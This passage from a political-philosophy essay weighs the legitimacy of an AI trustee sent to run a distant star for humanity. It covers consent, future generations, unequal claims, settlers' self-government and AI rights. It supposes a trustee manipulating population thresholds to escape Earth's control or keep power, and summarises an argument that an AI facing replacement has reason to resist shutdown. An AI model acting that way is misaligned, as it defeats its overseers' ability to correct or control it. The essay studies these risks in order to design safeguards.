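| Adult who voted against the launch | Fails | Passes if the vote was fair | Passes where she would do worse by deciding for herself | Passes only if she has an equal share of real control |
| Person born on Earth 1,000 years later | Fails | Passes only if her generation can vote on the terms | As above | Passes only if the trustee obeys amendments |
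| Citizen of a country that the launch left out | Fails | Fails | As above, if the trust benefits her too | Fails if the trustee controls choices she could otherwise make |
| Person living at the star | Passes only if she moved there knowing the terms | Passes only if residents can vote | Fails where the trustee puts Earth's interests first | Fails unless residents can control the trustee |

### People who refuse

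Someone who wants nothing from the trust could decline her share. If she wants distant worlds left alone, the trustee could keep her part of the star system untouched. But she might oppose any launch, perhaps because she thinks people have no right to another star or because she fears the machine. In that case, either she or everyone else would have to give way.

Hershovitz calls this the problem of losers. Under any workable procedure some people will lose, and a theory of democracy has to explain how far the result binds them. He does not try to solve the problem. Pettit suggests a "tough-luck test", under which people who lose should have reason to blame bad luck rather than a decision-maker who was hostile or indifferent to them.

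People accept losing a vote more easily when they might win the next one. If nobody can recall a launch, its opponents have no such chance, so the founders should need more than a narrow majority. For example, they could require two-thirds support in two votes held ten years apart. The votes could include people who had declined their shares, since a misaligned trustee could still endanger them.

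### Children and people not yet born

Some critics of republicanism object that children depend on their parents' power, and that most people think this is good for the children. A defender of AI trustees could similarly argue that humans would be like children beside a superintelligence. But adults do not become children because something cleverer exists. Parents also normally lose their power when a child grows up, while a trustee's power has no natural end. And although a court can remove a child from bad parents, a court on Earth could not remove the trustee.

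Consent and voting at launch seem inadequate because they leave out future generations. In the 100-light-year example, if 100 million people were born each year, 110 billion would be born between the launch and the arrival of the first report from the star, nearly 14 times as many as were alive at the launch.

Later generations could reasonably ask why they should live with arrangements that strangers made for them. People can ask this about their governments too, but Pettit argues that states do not dominate people just by existing, because nobody designed the worldwide system that makes states inescapable. The founders of a trust could not use this defence, because they would have designed the trust and sent it where nobody could retrieve it.

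The founders could answer part of the complaint by deciding less. They might fix only the safety rules, the method of amendment and a ban on irreversible changes, and let the people alive when the star starts producing something decide how to use it. This would give later generations more control than a detailed plan would, but only if the trustee obeyed their amendments.

### A launch without the rest

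One country or company might not wait for a worldwide vote. O'Brien's *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?* notes that states on Earth have usually claimed new resources on a first-come, first-served basis. The Outer Space Treaty rejects that approach for space. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* argues that treating space as humanity's common heritage also allows countries without space programmes to demand a share.

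A vote in the launching country could authorise the mission only on behalf of its own citizens. A company would have even less authority, since it might have only a few thousand shareholders. Outsiders might still benefit if the mandate included them, but they would depend on the launcher's generosity.

How badly the launch wronged outsiders would depend on how much the trustee took. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so a trustee that settled one and stopped would leave plenty for others, but one that copied itself and claimed every star it reached might leave none. Nearby stars are scarcer. Only a few hundred lie within 30 light-years, close enough that a young voter could live to see the result of her vote.

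Countries might agree on a rule that lets any of them launch without unanimous consent if it took no more than its share of nearby stars, followed common safety rules and could not copy its probes without permission. Other countries would still have to agree on the shares.

### Equal claims that people can sell

AI 2040's scheme would let people sell their claims to space. One critic wants to ban such sales, fearing a repeat of post-Soviet privatisation. A few people could end up holding most claims to distant stars even if nobody were desperate for money.

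As a rough illustration, if a fifth of the families who still held claims sold them in every 30-year generation, and no family ever bought back in, half the families would have sold after about 90 years. By the time the first report arrived from the star in the 100-light-year example, only about one family in 3,600 would still have a claim, so nearly all would have sold before anybody knew what was there. The real rate of selling might be much lower, and prices would probably rise as fewer families were left to sell.

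The critic's main concern is how long people could live. Staying alive and thinking both use up negentropy, roughly the usable energy and order in a physical system. Someone with 1,000 galaxies would have about 1,000 times as much as someone with one, and the critic compares this to sentencing the poorer person to die about 1,000 times sooner.

This argument applies mainly to people who could use a whole galaxy to prolong their lives, probably as digital minds. A biological human who lived for 1,000 years could not use all the output of even one star, so a share of a galaxy would be as good to her as the whole of it. The critic can reply that a rich future might still have its own kinds of fatal poverty, since people in today's rich countries die from lack of medicine or housing even though those countries are far wealthier than any society of 500 years ago.

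A commenter thought the critic had understated the danger, because the rich could use their property to get laws passed in their favour, and inequality would keep growing until the poor had nothing. The critic accepted that this could happen, but argued that a permanent underclass would be bad even if its property stayed safe.

Pettit's view falls between these positions. He accepts that free people can differ greatly in wealth, so that one travels by private plane and another by road, as long as they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. By that standard, a woman with 1,000 galaxies does not wrong a neighbour with one unless her wealth gives her power over the neighbour's choices. The commenter would say that such wealth always does. Whether it does is partly a question of fact, and may depend on how well a settled star can be defended.

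Another commenter questioned the critic's assumption that large-scale redistribution will remain politically impossible. People often defend inequality because they believe it rewards hard work, because they think markets need it, or because they hope to become rich themselves. Those reasons would be much weaker if AI systems did all the work.

Banning sales would not keep the claims equal if families could inherit them. Suppose that for ten generations, couples in one group of families have one child each, couples in another group have three, and people marry only within their own group. Each heir in the one-child group would end up with about 59,000 times as much as each heir in the three-child group.

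The founders could avoid this by ending each claim when its holder died and dividing the star's output equally among the people then alive. Trust lawyers call such a right a life interest. This arrangement would automatically include each new generation, although people could still increase their group's share by having more children. The founders would also need the critic's rule that a person's clones count as one claimant.

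### Dictators and dogmatic owners

Governments might prefer to divide space among themselves. One participant in a forum discussion of AI 2040 feared that a treaty giving China a share proportional to its population could put a dictator in charge of as many as 10⁵² future people. The participant thought this would be wrong even if those people's lives were worth living. Pettit's test explains why, since even a benevolent dictator would still dominate them.

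Excluding autocracies might be worse, because they could refuse to sign and race to claim stars instead. The writer recognized this problem and asked whether anyone had a better plan. Giving the claims to individuals would help somewhat, but even if the law banned sales, an autocracy could still tell its citizens how to use their claims. It would be safer to limit what any owner could do to people living on the property.

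Dogmatic individuals could cause similar trouble. One commenter on AI 2040 did not want large parts of the universe to go to fundamentalists, religious or secular. Another replied that agreements to live and let live have worked better than religious wars, and that settlers' beliefs would probably change within a few thousand years anyway. A third was less sure, because believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, and the practice might spread as people competed to show their devotion. An AI trustee built to resist drift would be very good at keeping believers faithful.

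In the same discussion, commenters suggested a right to leave and a ban on permanent commitments by people who do not understand what they are giving up. At a distant star, a right to leave would be of little use unless somebody were obliged to provide transport. Digital people could leave more easily, because a transmitter could send them at the speed of light to any other settlement that agreed to run them.

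### When people come to live there

A trustee might admit settlers, receive digital people by radio or create new minds to help with its work. If its mandate still required it to run the star for Earth, it would be ruling the residents for the benefit of people who live elsewhere. Even the League of Nations' mandates, for all their failures, were officially meant to serve the well-being of the inhabitants.

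Governing lightly would not remove the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a colony that an empire mostly leaves alone. The colonists win independence, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. On the republican view they are freer than before, because the empire could have interfered whenever it liked. Joseph Priestley made this point about the American colonies in 1769, writing that a power able to take one penny from them could take their last.

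The trustee would also fail Raz's test where Earth's interests conflicted with the residents'. Raz thinks an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people who must obey them. If the trustee rationed residents' computing power to send more research to Earth, it would be acting on Earth's reasons instead of theirs. It would also have a conflict of interest under the fiduciary theory, because it would owe its loyalty to the people it governed but have a mandate to serve Earth.

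People on Earth would still have some claims. They paid for the probe, and may have given up other things because they expected a return. They also need protection from whatever the residents might build or launch. These are good reasons to repay the investment and restrict dangerous weapons, but not to rule the residents forever.

A tiny share of the star's output would meet Earth's material claims, so the residents need not give up much. The serious dispute would be over who governed the star.

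The founders could arrange a handover in advance. Under the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, an American territory could elect an assembly once it had 5,000 free adult men, and could apply to become a state once it had 60,000 free inhabitants. A mandate could set similar thresholds that would take effect without an order from Earth. Earth would keep a small fixed share and the right to have safety rules enforced, and residents would otherwise govern themselves.

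Population thresholds would be easy to manipulate if minds could be copied. A trustee that wanted to escape Earth's control could create 60,000 residents in an afternoon, and one that wanted to stay in power could refuse to admit anyone. The founders could forbid the trustee to create minds without permission from Earth, and require an independent nightwatchman to check who lived there. But if the trustee broke the rule, the new residents should still have the same rights, because they would not have chosen how they came to exist.

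By almost any of these tests, residents have the stronger claim to govern their star. Founders who want people on Earth to stay in control of a star should therefore keep it uninhabited.

### What the trustee might be owed

If the trustee had interests of its own, there would be someone to consider even at an uninhabited star. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Their main reason is that this would protect humans, and their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

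Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the developer has a reason to shut the system down and the system has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein think threats of punishment would not help, because the system already expects to be shut down. They doubt that a right not to be shut down would help much either, because humans could not credibly promise to keep respecting it, and any benefit to one side would come at the other's expense.

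Humans and AIs could both benefit from trade, for example if humans offered computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Salib and Goldstein warn that this works only for bargains small enough for courts to enforce. Courts couldn't enforce an agreement between the two sides not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue.

A perfectly aligned trustee would not need these incentives, because it would already want what its beneficiaries want. The incentives could help with a partly aligned trustee, but mostly before launch, while it could still trade with people often and courts could reach both sides. The founders might use those years to learn whether it keeps its bargains. An agreement about the whole star would be much like the one nobody could enforce.

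The trustee's own welfare is a separate reason for giving it rights. In an earlier version of their article, Salib and Goldstein argue that the rights they propose would also protect AI systems' well-being, if they have any. This protection would matter for a machine that had to work on people's behalf for thousands of years.

The trustee's designers might reply that they had made it enjoy the work. Pettit describes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's objection that if freedom only meant being able to do what one wants, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. Designers who made a machine want only to serve would have done something similar on its behalf. The comparison is imperfect, because a prisoner usually had other wishes first, while the trustee might never have had any.

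Since nobody knows how to resolve this, the founders could take a few modest precautions. Before launch, they could ask the system whether it accepted the job, though its answer would be weak evidence if they had trained it to say yes. They could also reserve a small part of the star for the system's own use and let it resign, as human trustees usually can. If it resigned, a copy of the system as it was at launch could take over, but that copy might eventually want to leave for the same reasons.
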